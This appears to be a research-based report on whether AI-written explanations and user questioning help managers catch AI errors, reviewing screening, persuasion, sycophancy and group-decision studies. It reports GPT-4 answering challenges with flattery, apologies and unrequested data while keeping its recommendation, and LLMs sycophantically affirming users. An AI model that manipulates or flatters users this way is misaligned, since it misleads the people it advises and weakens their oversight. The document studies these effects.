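A written explanation can help a manager catch errors only if bad reasons make her less willing to follow the recommendation. The argument therefore assumes, as its fifth premise, that readers respond to the quality of the reasons and not to their style. Researchers can test this by giving some people only a recommendation and others the same recommendation with an explanation. If the premise is true, the explanation should make people follow right recommendations more often and wrong ones less often. If the explanation merely persuades, they will follow both more often.

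Experiments on adding explanations provide fairly strong evidence that explanations often make people agree with the AI more. They provide moderate evidence that explanations usually fail to improve decisions, and weak evidence that explanations make decisions worse.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

One of the most realistic tests took place at MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for projects with a social purpose and awards up to $1 million in funding. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) had 228 people screen 48 real proposals from a global health competition. The researchers counted 72 of them as experts, all MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers. The other 156 came from the wider community. They made 3,002 decisions in total, or about 13 each.

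In this first round, a screener decides only whether a proposal is good enough to advance. Many firms make similar decisions about investments, suppliers or ideas from staff. Lane and colleagues cite research showing that venture capital firms consider an average of 101 opportunities for every deal they close, so most proposals get little attention and a mistaken rejection is usually final.

The screeners applied a standard list of criteria. Some were objective (based on measurable facts) and others were subjective (based on personal judgement). For each proposal, GPT-4 recommended a pass or fail and listed any criteria the proposal failed. Every screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

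Screeners agreed with GPT-4 much more often when they could see its recommendation. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), gives the increase as 19%, but an abstract of the same paper reproduced on the blog Ethical Psychology (2025) gives it as 19 percentage points. The second figure is probably right. Okoone, a technology vendor, reports in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post about a 2026 revision, that screeners made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time without AI and about 75% of the time with either kind of AI advice. Adding 19 percentage points to 54% gives 73%, which is close to that result, while a 19% increase gives only 64%.

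The 19 points are the effect of having AI advice at all, and the written rationale had a narrower effect. In the 2024 version, the rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective criteria. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, screeners who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. Experts were affected as much as everyone else. These results are compatible with screeners agreeing with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions. If a quarter of its recommendations were subjective rejections, for example, a 12-point increase on those would raise overall agreement by only three points.

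A rationale may matter more for subjective criteria because a screener can check a factual claim against the application but has no similar way to check the claim that an idea lacks originality. Records of mouse clicks give this explanation some support. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale. When the grounds were subjective, those who clicked more were more likely to agree with it. But the researchers did not control how much people clicked, and screeners who already doubted a rejection may have clicked more because they were looking for a reason to override it.

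### The promising ideas that screeners rejected

AI advice also made screeners stricter. In the 2024 version, either kind of advice made them 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Citing the revised paper, Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that rationales strengthened this tendency, because screeners were particularly likely to follow a recommendation to reject when it came with a rationale.

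According to Okoone, the researchers attribute this partly to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting a proposal is also easy to defend and commits nobody to anything. The structure of the task may contribute too, because one serious fault can be enough to reject a proposal, but one strength is never enough to pass it. A paragraph about a single fault can therefore look like a complete case for rejection.

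The researchers judged the screeners' decisions against those of four human experts. Rejecting a proposal the experts would have advanced counted as a false negative, and advancing one they would have rejected counted as a false positive. Okoone reports that rationales reduced false positives but substantially increased false negatives.

The four experts could be wrong about which proposals would succeed in practice, so the experiment cannot show how many successful projects the screeners would have rejected. The 2025 version also warns that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. Lane and colleagues word this cautiously, and the general increase in false negatives is not enough to establish it.

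Trading false positives for false negatives can be expensive even if the total number of errors falls. Suppose explanations prevent four false positives in every 100 proposals but cause three more false negatives, so the firm makes one more right decision. If a weak proposal costs €2,000 in further review before somebody rejects it, and a good proposal is worth €50,000, the firm saves €8,000 and loses €150,000. The same may be true in fraud control, because a missed fraud can cost much more than an unnecessary investigation.

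### Two versions of the result

The 2025 and 2026 versions differ on whether explained recommendations were better than no AI. In 2025, Lane and colleagues reported that AI recommendations with and without explanations both led to better decisions than screening without AI, and that adding explanations brought no further improvement. In the 2026 version, as Wright quotes it, recommendations alone "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Neither Wright nor Okoone explains the change.

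A small change in the analysis could have determined whether explained recommendations showed a significant benefit. Suppose screeners make 60% of decisions correctly without AI, 63% with an explained recommendation and 66% with a bare one, and that the experiment can reliably detect only differences of four points or more. The researchers would find a significant benefit from bare recommendations but not from explained ones, and no significant difference between the two. If a different statistical model or a different way of using the experts' ratings made the comparison slightly more precise, the three-point gain from explained recommendations would also become significant. The researchers may instead have corrected a more substantial problem.

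Neither version shows any sign that adding the rationale worked better than giving the recommendation alone. A firm needs this comparison when deciding whether to add written explanations to advice it already receives. It is less certain whether explained advice is better than no advice.

It is also a single experiment, with one older model and one competition. The 3,002 decisions concern only 48 proposals, so a few unusual proposals could affect the result. The Innovation Growth Lab's trial database includes a plan that appears to describe this experiment. The plan was for around 400 participants, but only 228 took part.

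### More agreement with right and wrong advice

In May 2026, researchers tested the same question with 320 participants in a preregistered experiment, meaning they had recorded their plan in advance. Some participants saw only an AI's predictions, while others also saw explanations that GPT-4o had written to be more or less persuasive. The explanations made people agree more with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, and had no significant effect on accuracy. This pattern would be expected if the explanations worked as persuasion.

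The effect also predates chatbots. In their 2021 study, which included the LSAT questions, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations without improving the joint result. So the effect does not depend on an LLM's fluent prose, though fluent prose may strengthen it.

There are exceptions. For example, Spillner and colleagues' bogus Eurovision explanations had no such effect, and the drawn paths in the hard mazes reduced overreliance.

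Explanations can also reduce agreement by revealing something the reader objects to. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When the explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who were not white, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit. This is underreliance if the measure is profit, but participants may have understood the recommendation and refused to discriminate, so it would be wrong to count all the overrides as errors of judgement.

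Chan's lenders evidently responded to the content of the reasons. So premise 5 is not simply false, because people can read an explanation, dislike it and decide differently. But an explanation of a wrong business recommendation rarely contains anything that objectionable. The page about Poland cites demand, rivals and margins, which a good recommendation would also cite.

### Why a good story persuades

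Readers may take coherence as a sign that an explanation is right. Lane and colleagues found that screeners followed GPT-4 more when its rationale was persuasive and its comments on the different criteria were consistent with each other. But the same LLM wrote all the comments on a proposal, so their consistency is little evidence that they are right.

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) studied how one person can influence another by proposing an explanation of objective information, using an experiment that did not involve AI. The explanations shifted people's beliefs, and those that fitted the facts better were more persuasive, which is more reasonable than people being swayed by style. The people proposing the explanations anticipated that a better fit would persuade more and tailored their explanations to the facts.

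Tailoring weakens fit as evidence. Suppose a recommendation has an 80% chance of being right. A human analyst who recommends the right option can give reasons that fit the facts 90% of the time, but when she recommends the wrong option she manages it only 30% of the time. If her reasons fit, the chance that she is right rises to

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 92%.

Suppose an LLM can find reasons that fit 95% of the time, whether its recommendation is right or wrong. Reasons that fit are then no evidence that the recommendation is right, so the chance stays at 80% even after a director has judged their content. If she reads the LLM's page as she would read the analyst's, she will be 92% sure when she should be 80% sure.

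In a randomised trial described in MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), deceptive AI explanations made people believe more false information than they did without AI, and could persuade them more than accurate explanations did. One likely reason is that a deceptive explanation can include whatever supports its conclusion, true or not. An LLM that misreads a market report isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the trial is a poor guide to how often business explanations mislead, but it does show that a wrong explanation can be more convincing than an accurate one.

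A reader who notices a bad reason may still not know what to do about it. MIT Solve later adopted an AI screening tool, and *Did AI Get It Right?*, also from MIT Solve, reports on an audit of 80 proposals that the tool had passed or failed. Human reviewers agreed with 70 of the decisions. But for 53% of the proposals that both the tool and the reviewers rejected, the reviewers considered at least one of the tool's stated reasons incorrect. They rated its longer written rationales more favorably, judging 63% of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

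The tool therefore often rejected a proposal correctly but gave a wrong reason. A reviewer who overrode it whenever she found a wrong reason would have advanced many weak proposals. Wrong reasons could still be a useful warning if they were more common when the decision was wrong, but the 53% covers only rejections that the humans also made, so it doesn't show whether this was the case.

### When extra agreement helps

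Persuasion can help when an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, because they tend to decide better when they follow it more often. In the earlier example, the selective manager and the suspicious manager use an LLM that is right in 80 decisions out of 100. Suppose explanations persuade both managers to drop half of their overrides, regardless of whether the LLM is right.

| | Right decisions without explanations | Wrong recommendations still overridden | Right recommendations still overridden | Right decisions with explanations |
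|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selective manager** | 85 | 5 | 2.5 | 82.5 |
| **Suspicious manager** | 76 | 6 | 8 | 78 |

The same explanations make the selective manager worse and the suspicious manager better, moving both managers' scores halfway towards the LLM's score of 80. Such persuasion can raise a poor judge to the AI's level but cannot raise anyone above it, so it cannot produce complementarity. A firm whose managers resemble the suspicious one would still benefit.

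A short formula gives the effect in general. Let a be the share of recommendations that are right. If an explanation raises agreement with right recommendations by x percentage points and with wrong ones by y points, then in a choice between two options accuracy changes by

a × x − (1 − a) × y.

When the AI is right 80% of the time, explanations lower accuracy only if they raise agreement with wrong advice by more than four times as many percentage points as agreement with right advice. This can happen because people often follow nearly all of the right advice already, which leaves little room for an increase. The selective manager accepted 75 of the 80 right recommendations without explanations. Explanations raise her agreement with right advice by about 3 points and with wrong advice by 25, a ratio of eight. For the suspicious manager, the increases are 10 and 30 points, a ratio of three,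 so explanations lower accuracy only for the selective manager.

The formula also suggests one reason experiments can find more agreement but no change in accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and explanations raise agreement with its advice by 5 points, whether the advice is right or wrong. Accuracy should rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment with a few hundred participants could easily miss. A result of "no significant effect" therefore does not prove that explanations have no effect. If the experiment was precise enough to detect a large improvement, however, the result makes one unlikely, and the usual argument for explanations would lead a firm to expect a large improvement.

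In Spitzer and colleagues' study of building styles, the AI was always right, so any explanation that made people agree with it more often also made them more accurate. Higher accuracy in such a study does not show that people can use explanations to tell good advice from bad.

The MIT Solve result is harder to attribute to general persuasion. Screeners followed recommendations with explanations at least about as often as those without, but in the revised paper only those without explanations improved their decisions. If GPT-4 was better than the screeners, a general increase in agreement should have helped. Unless the difference is due to chance, the explanations must have led screeners to follow more of the wrong advice or less of the right advice. The increase in false negatives suggests that wrong rejections were at least part of the problem.

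A current model would probably make fewer screening mistakes, so extra agreement with it would do less harm on average. But the selective manager's good overrides came from knowledge the LLM lacked, and a better explanation of the LLM's view would not replace it.

### Whether explanations make decisions worse

Press reports of the MIT Solve experiment sometimes claim more than its results support. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, which reposts the opening of a Computerworld article, reports that explanations degrade human judgement. The same piece quotes the researchers as concluding only that explanations "do not necessarily improve decision-making". False negatives increased, which is evidence of harm, but false positives fell. To show that decisions became worse overall, the researchers would have to weigh one change against the other,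 and the result would depend on how serious each kind of error is.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people who read an LLM's explanation caught 16.2% of its mistakes, while those who instead saw its estimate of the probability that its answer was right caught 37.5%. The first version of the paper presented this as a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 the researchers published a revision with a new title and the more careful conclusion that no single kind of support works for every task.

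The percentages are the same in both versions, but in the revision the differences between the four kinds of support are not statistically significant (p = 0.055). If all four worked equally well, differences at least this large would appear by chance about one time in 18, so the result is only weak evidence that they differ. The comparison also doesn't show what caused the difference. The probability may have helped people catch errors, so the explanation may not have done any harm. A group that catches more errors may also reject more good advice.

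Some evidence of harm comes from older kinds of explanation. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues found that people were less accurate with LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each piece of data contributed to a prediction, than with the raw data alone. These methods produce scores or charts, which readers may misinterpret for reasons that do not apply to prose, so the finding is only indirect evidence about written explanations.

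Explanations have also been tested in medicine, where professionals' errors can be serious. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and people without medical training looked at images of skin. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations could do more harm than good in some situations. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to online volunteers or innovation contests. But diagnosing from an image is different from forecasting a market, and harm in some situations does not imply harm on average.

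In Chan's second experiment, by contrast, explanations made people's decisions more accurate when they complemented information the participants already had, but participants still undervalued them. A sales director might benefit in the same way if an LLM explained that its forecast assumed no new competitor, and she knew from a supplier that one was about to open a factory near Warsaw. She could then see how to combine her knowledge with the forecast, which she could not do from the figure alone.

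## What happens when people question the AI

Most of the experiments on explanations gave people a fixed text and asked for a decision. A defender of explanations could call this a poor test, because a manager can question an LLM as she would a colleague. If the sales director doubts the page about Poland, she can ask where the market figure comes from, object to the answer and ask again.

Questioning an LLM improves a user's decision only if its answers differ between right and wrong recommendations. Asking which products a market figure covers could help, because the answer would be different for a sound analysis than for a flawed one. Asking "Are you sure?" helps only if the LLM stands by right recommendations more often than by wrong ones.

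People also seem to argue less with an AI than with a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but an LLM wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed, so participants in the experiments may have seen little point in arguing. The director, however, is only testing the recommendation, so she doesn't need to win the argument. The questions also had no right answer, so the experiments cannot show that arguing less leads to worse decisions.

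### Consultants who tried to check GPT-4's advice

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, examines how an LLM responds when users doubt it. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers followed 72 BCG consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The task closely resembles the one in the earlier BCG trial. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of them requests to clarify or justify a suggestion, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. Perhaps 244 used GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to check its answers, but neither article explains the difference.

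When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but kept its conclusion. As the challenges continued, it used a wider mix of tactics, which the researchers sorted by Aristotle's three kinds of appeal (to credibility, logic and emotion).

| Appeal | What GPT-4's replies contained |
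|---|---|
| **Credibility (ethos)** | Apologies that treated errors as minor, conspicuous calculations, and remarks that the user had not supplied the data |
| **Logic (logos)** | Comparisons, precise-looking figures, and reworked analyses that supported the same conclusion |
| **Emotion (pathos)** | Agreement with the consultant, echoes of the consultant's wording, and frequent use of "we" |

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that GPT-4 also produced large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. Some replies looked like concessions, but GPT-4 could write "You are correct in your assessment" and still recommend the same brand, so a manager has to check whether the recommendation itself changed.

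Although the study is good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote, it is weak evidence of how those replies affected decisions. It had no comparable group of consultants who did not question GPT-4, so it cannot show whether questioning made people choose worse brands. It also classified replies by their style of argument, not their accuracy, and a good analyst who is challenged on a sound recommendation will produce more figures too. To show that GPT-4's reaction misleads people, researchers would have to compare its replies when its recommendation was right with its replies when it was wrong. One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". She was referring to the practice of having people check AI output, but the study cannot support such a broad conclusion.

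Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. His first objection is fair. The earlier trial partly rebuts the second. The great majority of its consultants without AI chose the brand that the researchers considered right, so the evidence in that case must have pointed fairly clearly to one brand.

Experiments on political persuasion show more directly that conversations can change minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 LLMs discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian report of a Bloomberg column, says that a ten-minute conversation was much more persuasive than a fixed 200-word statement. When the researchers told models to focus on facts and information, the models made about 25 claims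 per conversation, and one GPT-4 model's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Much of AI's persuasive power seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuaded people more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A longer conversation therefore gives the director more chances to find an error, but also more claims to check.

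These researchers told the LLMs to persuade, which a firm would not normally do. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also argues that such results have not carried over to the real world, but it focuses on political campaigns and intelligence agencies. A campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot, while a manager who asks an LLM for advice has already started the conversation.

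### Models that give way

An LLM can also make the opposite mistake and give in to a user who is wrong. Suppose the plan for Poland is sound, but the director wrongly believes demand there is falling. She objects, and the LLM apologises and recommends staying out.

LLMs often agree with users. tportal's *Mračna strana chatbotova*, a Croatian news report, describes research by Stanford and Carnegie Mellon on 11 models, including GPT-5. The models were almost 50% more likely than people to affirm users' views in comparable situations. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, said that this tendency is hard to remove because models generally treat the user's description of a situation as accurate. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced the share of excessively agreeable answers from 14.5% to under 6%. Affirming a user's view differs from abandoning a correct recommendation, but an LLM that accepts the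 director's claim about falling demand could easily do both.

If an LLM defends nearly every recommendation when challenged, or gives up nearly every one, its reaction is weak evidence of whether a particular recommendation is right. The table compares three imaginary LLMs. In each case, 80% of the LLM's recommendations are right, and the director objects to all of them without offering new facts.

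| | Stands by right recommendations | Stands by wrong recommendations | Chance the recommendation is right if the LLM stands by it | Chance it was right if the LLM gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stubborn** | 95% | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| **Compliant** | 20% | 15% | 84% | 79% |
| **Discerning** | 90% | 20% | 95% | 33% |

When the stubborn LLM keeps its recommendation, as it usually does, the chance that it is right rises only from 80% to 81%. When the compliant LLM backs down, as it usually does, the chance falls only to 79%. If entering and staying out matter equally and the director has no other evidence, she should follow the original recommendation from either LLM, however it reacts. She would have reason to override the recommendation only if the discerning LLM backed down.

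A firm could estimate the first two columns by objecting to an LLM's answers to questions it already knows the answers to. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar test of whether a model yields to objections. Over several turns, the researchers tell the model that a plausible wrong answer is correct, either using one of six persuasive techniques or just repeating the claim, which gives the model no new evidence for switching its answer.

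The same LLM may defend its answer in one conversation and retract it in the next. If the director asks it to justify the plan, it may well produce a justification, and if she tells it that the plan is wrong, it may well produce an apology. Its response would then depend more on her wording than on conditions in the Polish market.

### Beliefs before and after questioning

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, measured how questioning an LLM changes what people believe. Their 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants chose an answer and stated their confidence, questioned GPT-3.5 as they liked, and could then revise both. They knew GPT-3.5 was usually but not always right. The researchers had recorded its answers in advance and arranged for three of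 the four answers each person received to be right.

Participants also received advice on how to question the AI. They could ask for specific facts before asking for an answer, ask for detailed reasoning, or present each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation.

On average, questioning GPT-3.5 raised the probability people gave to its answer from 53% to 81%. The rise was larger when the answer was right, but people also moved towards wrong answers. With the average changes, someone who began at 50% would end at 82% when GPT-3.5 was right and 69% when it was wrong.

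Some of this movement was reasonable. Someone who knows only that an LLM favours one answer, and that such answers are right three times in four, should be 75% confident in that answer. After questioning the LLM, people were slightly more confident than that in right answers and slightly less confident in wrong ones. They learned something from the conversations, but usually too little to make them reject a wrong answer.

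Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by always adopting GPT-3.5's recorded answer. By a rough calculation, they overrode 72 of its 192 wrong answers, but also about 100 of its 576 right ones.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome a wrong answer. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer in that conversation, so the participant had no error to find. Another 12 successes did not result from good questioning, for instance because the participant had entered the wrong choice by accident or had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. Skilled questioning therefore corrected only about a fifth of the wrong answers, even though participants had received advice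 on how to question the AI and spent about seven minutes on each question.

Half of the participants first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both options. They moved less towards its answer: someone who began at 50% would end at about 74% instead of 83%. They also did better when GPT-3.5 was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Overall, 73% of their answers were right, compared with 69% in the group without the arguments, but the planned test showed no significant benefit. There was also no clear sign that the arguments reduced movement towards wrong answers more than towards right ones, and the final probabilities of those who read them were somewhat less accurate. Asking for the case against Poland may therefore make the director more cautious without making her much better at telling a good plan from a bad one.

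A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people who questioned an LLM did better than either people or the LLM alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data on factual questions and found that people were less often right when the conversation went beyond one exchange. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But participants may also have done better than the LLM alone by answering what they already knew and following the LLM on everything else, which requires no skill at finding its errors.

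### When the AI asks the questions

LLMs increasingly ask users questions before answering. The director might have to say whether she prefers a distributor or her own sales team, and whether a fast launch matters more than a cheap one. Answering these questions should produce a more suitable plan, but may also make her review it less carefully.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people each make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, with help from an LLM. The LLM first asked half of them two clarifying questions about their preferences. Everyone received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one, for example by exceeding a budget. Participants could find these errors by comparing the answers with their instructions.

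Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the LLM's answers, asked for fewer changes and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. Their general trust in the LLM did not change, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect. They were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. If the LLM asks the director about distributors and then proposes the kind she prefers, she may be less likely to notice that the proposed distributor requires a longer contract than the board allows.

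It is sensible for people to accept personalised answers somewhat more readily, because an answer that reflects their preferences should need fewer changes. That does not justify accepting an answer that breaks a stated requirement. The experiment does not separate the effect of asking people questions from that of giving them a personalised answer, but an office LLM normally does both.

### Questions that help

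The most useful questions lead the director to evidence outside the conversation. She could ask for the page of the market report that contains the figure. The table's heading there would show her the error, however well the LLM argues for Poland. Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance. Randazzo and colleagues also advise checking facts outside the chat, according to Walsh.

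Asking about the same fact in separate conversations can also help, because if the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence, since an LLM that misreads a table once may misread it again. Neutral wording helps too. "Which products does this figure include?" gives the LLM less to agree with than "This covers coffee machines, doesn't it?"

Walsh also reports advice to ask for neutral, academic answers instead of confident stories. Okumura's experiment partly supports this, since models were far more cautious in academic answers. But a more cautious answer might not have exposed the wrong market figure.

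A source helps only if the reader compares it with the right claim. In a pilot experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people an answer that contradicted a source they could open, and only one identified the error. Of the 180 people in the main experiment, 143 had said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI.

Looking up an AI's answer can also reassure people who should have become more doubtful. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with its guidance on how to check them. With or without that guidance, they became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. The director could make the same mistake by searching for news about Polish coffee drinking. She might find good evidence that demand is growing, which the LLM had right, and never check the size of the market.

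## Committees, shared AI advice and divided responsibility

Important business decisions often pass through several people. For example, a sales director takes her plan for Poland to the board, the head of finance reviews the figures, and the chief executive signs it. If they judge the plan separately, one of them may catch an error the director missed. They are less likely to catch it if they all ask the same LLM.

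Groups can decide better than their members because members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a vote, and know different facts, which they can pool in a discussion. A shared AI adviser can weaken both advantages.

### Five votes and one adviser

Suppose five board members each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The board decides by majority vote, so it is right whenever at least three members are right. The chance of that is

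10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 84%.

If all five members consult an LLM that is right 80% of the time and always adopt its answer, each member's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But the board's accuracy falls from 84% to 80%, because five identical votes are no more accurate than one.

Few boards would copy an LLM every time. In the table, each member adopts the LLM's answer in some share of decisions, chosen at random, and judges alone in the rest. The LLM's errors are independent of the members' own.

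| How often each member adopts the LLM's answer | Each member is right | The board is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 70% | 83.7% |
| **25% of decisions** | 72.5% | 84.6% |
| **50%** | 75% | 82.6% |
| **75%** | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| **Always** | 80% | 80% |

A little reliance on the LLM helps the board slightly. Once reliance reaches 25%, any further increase makes the board less accurate, even though each member becomes more accurate. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), on groups whose members use shared decision aids, describes a trade-off between individual accuracy and the diversity of predictions. A firm that tested an LLM on managers one at a time would see only the gain in individual accuracy.

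Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found a similar trade-off, in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike and reduced the knowledge that people had and the AI lacked. The researchers suggest personalising the advice, which worked well for both individuals and crowds.

The board's loss in the example depends on its members judging independently. Real board members read the same reports and often have similar careers. Suppose all five share a single judgement in some decisions, which is right 70% of the time, and judge independently in the rest. If they share a judgement in more than about 27% of decisions, the board would do better to copy the LLM. Even a fully independent board would do better to copy an LLM that was right more than 84% of the time.

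The board would do better still if it used the LLM only to settle close votes. Suppose the members vote before they see its answer, and follow it only when they split three to two. At least four of the five are right in 53% of decisions. The board splits three to two in another 44%, and the LLM gets 80% of those right, so the board is right 0.53 + 0.44 × 0.8 = 88% of the time. The gain would be smaller if the LLM had read the same reports as the members, because its answer would partly repeat evidence they had already considered.

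*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) lists independence among the conditions for a crowd to be wise, along with diverse opinions, specialised knowledge and a way to combine the answers. Independence is compatible with discussion. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), people first answered alone and then agreed on answers in small groups. Averaging as few as four of the group answers was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual ones. Discussion can expose a bad argument or bring out a fact that only one person knew, and neither happens when five managers separately adopt an LLM's answer.

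### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose everyone on the board knows two reasons to enter Poland: demand is growing and a good distributor is interested. Only the head of finance knows that protecting the firm against exchange-rate changes would cost half the margin. Only the head of logistics knows that the warehouse is full, and only the head of service knows that the firm has nobody to repair machines in Poland. If all five facts matter equally, each of these three people sees two reasons to enter and one to stay out. Together they know three reasons to stay out and two to enter, but they will discover this only if all three share what they know.

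Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups often get such problems wrong because they spend their time discussing information everyone already has. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gives three well-documented reasons: it is hard to keep track of many facts at once, quiet members keep their knowledge to themselves, and groups settle too early on a favourite.

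A shared LLM could make the problem worse. If every board member has read the same summary of the same files, they will have more facts in common, and these may take up more of the meeting. The summary will also omit the fact that the warehouse is full if the head of logistics never wrote it down. This risk is plausible, but the experiment by Córdova and colleagues tested a more hopeful use of an LLM, in which it managed the discussion without recommending an answer.

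In one experiment, 138 groups of three strangers used text chat to choose the best of three candidates for an academic post. Everyone saw four attributes of each candidate, and each member saw two more that the others did not. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different person. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 monitored the chat. When it rated an intervention as helpful enough, it summarised the discussion, prompted a quiet member or argued for an alternative that the group was neglecting. It was not given the ratings or told who the best candidate was.

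Without the LLM, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). This rose to 26 of 46 (56.5%) both when the LLM wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. With so few groups, the true improvement could be slight or very large. Groups that received public messages revealed more of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7. Private messages had no clear effect on how many of these facts groups revealed, though those groups repeated shared information about half as often.

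Part of the improvement may have come from groups agreeing more often. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the LLM were much more likely to vote unanimously. In some groups without it, two members may have chosen the right candidate, which would be enough on a board that decides by majority. It is also unclear from the experiment which kind of message helped. Córdova and colleagues mention an earlier study in which an LLM facilitator led groups to share more information but did not reliably make their decisions more accurate.

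One of the three interventions is a devil's advocate, someone who deliberately argues against an emerging consensus. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had already given this role to an LLM in groups that receive AI advice. An LLM can object to almost any plan, so its objection is little evidence that the plan is bad. The objection helps mainly if it prompts someone to share relevant information, such as what the head of logistics knows about the warehouse.

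An LLM might be especially useful when a junior employee disagrees with powerful colleagues, because it has no career to risk. A junior participant quoted in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) felt less isolated when an LLM played devil's advocate: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another participant thought that if the outcome would be the same, the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI. The researchers hypothesize that moderate challenge improves decisions, while too much overloads the group.

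An LLM that argues against the majority may be less helpful if it also speaks for the junior member. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two systems. In one, the LLM wrote its own counterarguments to the majority, which broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere. In the other, the person in the minority could also send objections privately to the LLM, which reworded them and posted them as its own. This kept the objector anonymous but often made participants feel less safe and less satisfied.

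### Asking several AIs

A manager without a committee can put the same question to several AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether this helps. In their main comparison, 260 people each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. Depending on the task, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

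In two of the tasks, people did better with advice from three AIs than from one. They were right about 74% of the time instead of 71% when predicting income, and the typical score in the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Advice from five AIs was not significantly better than advice from one in any task. When the five split three to two, people did no better after the advice than before it, possibly because they found the disagreement confusing.

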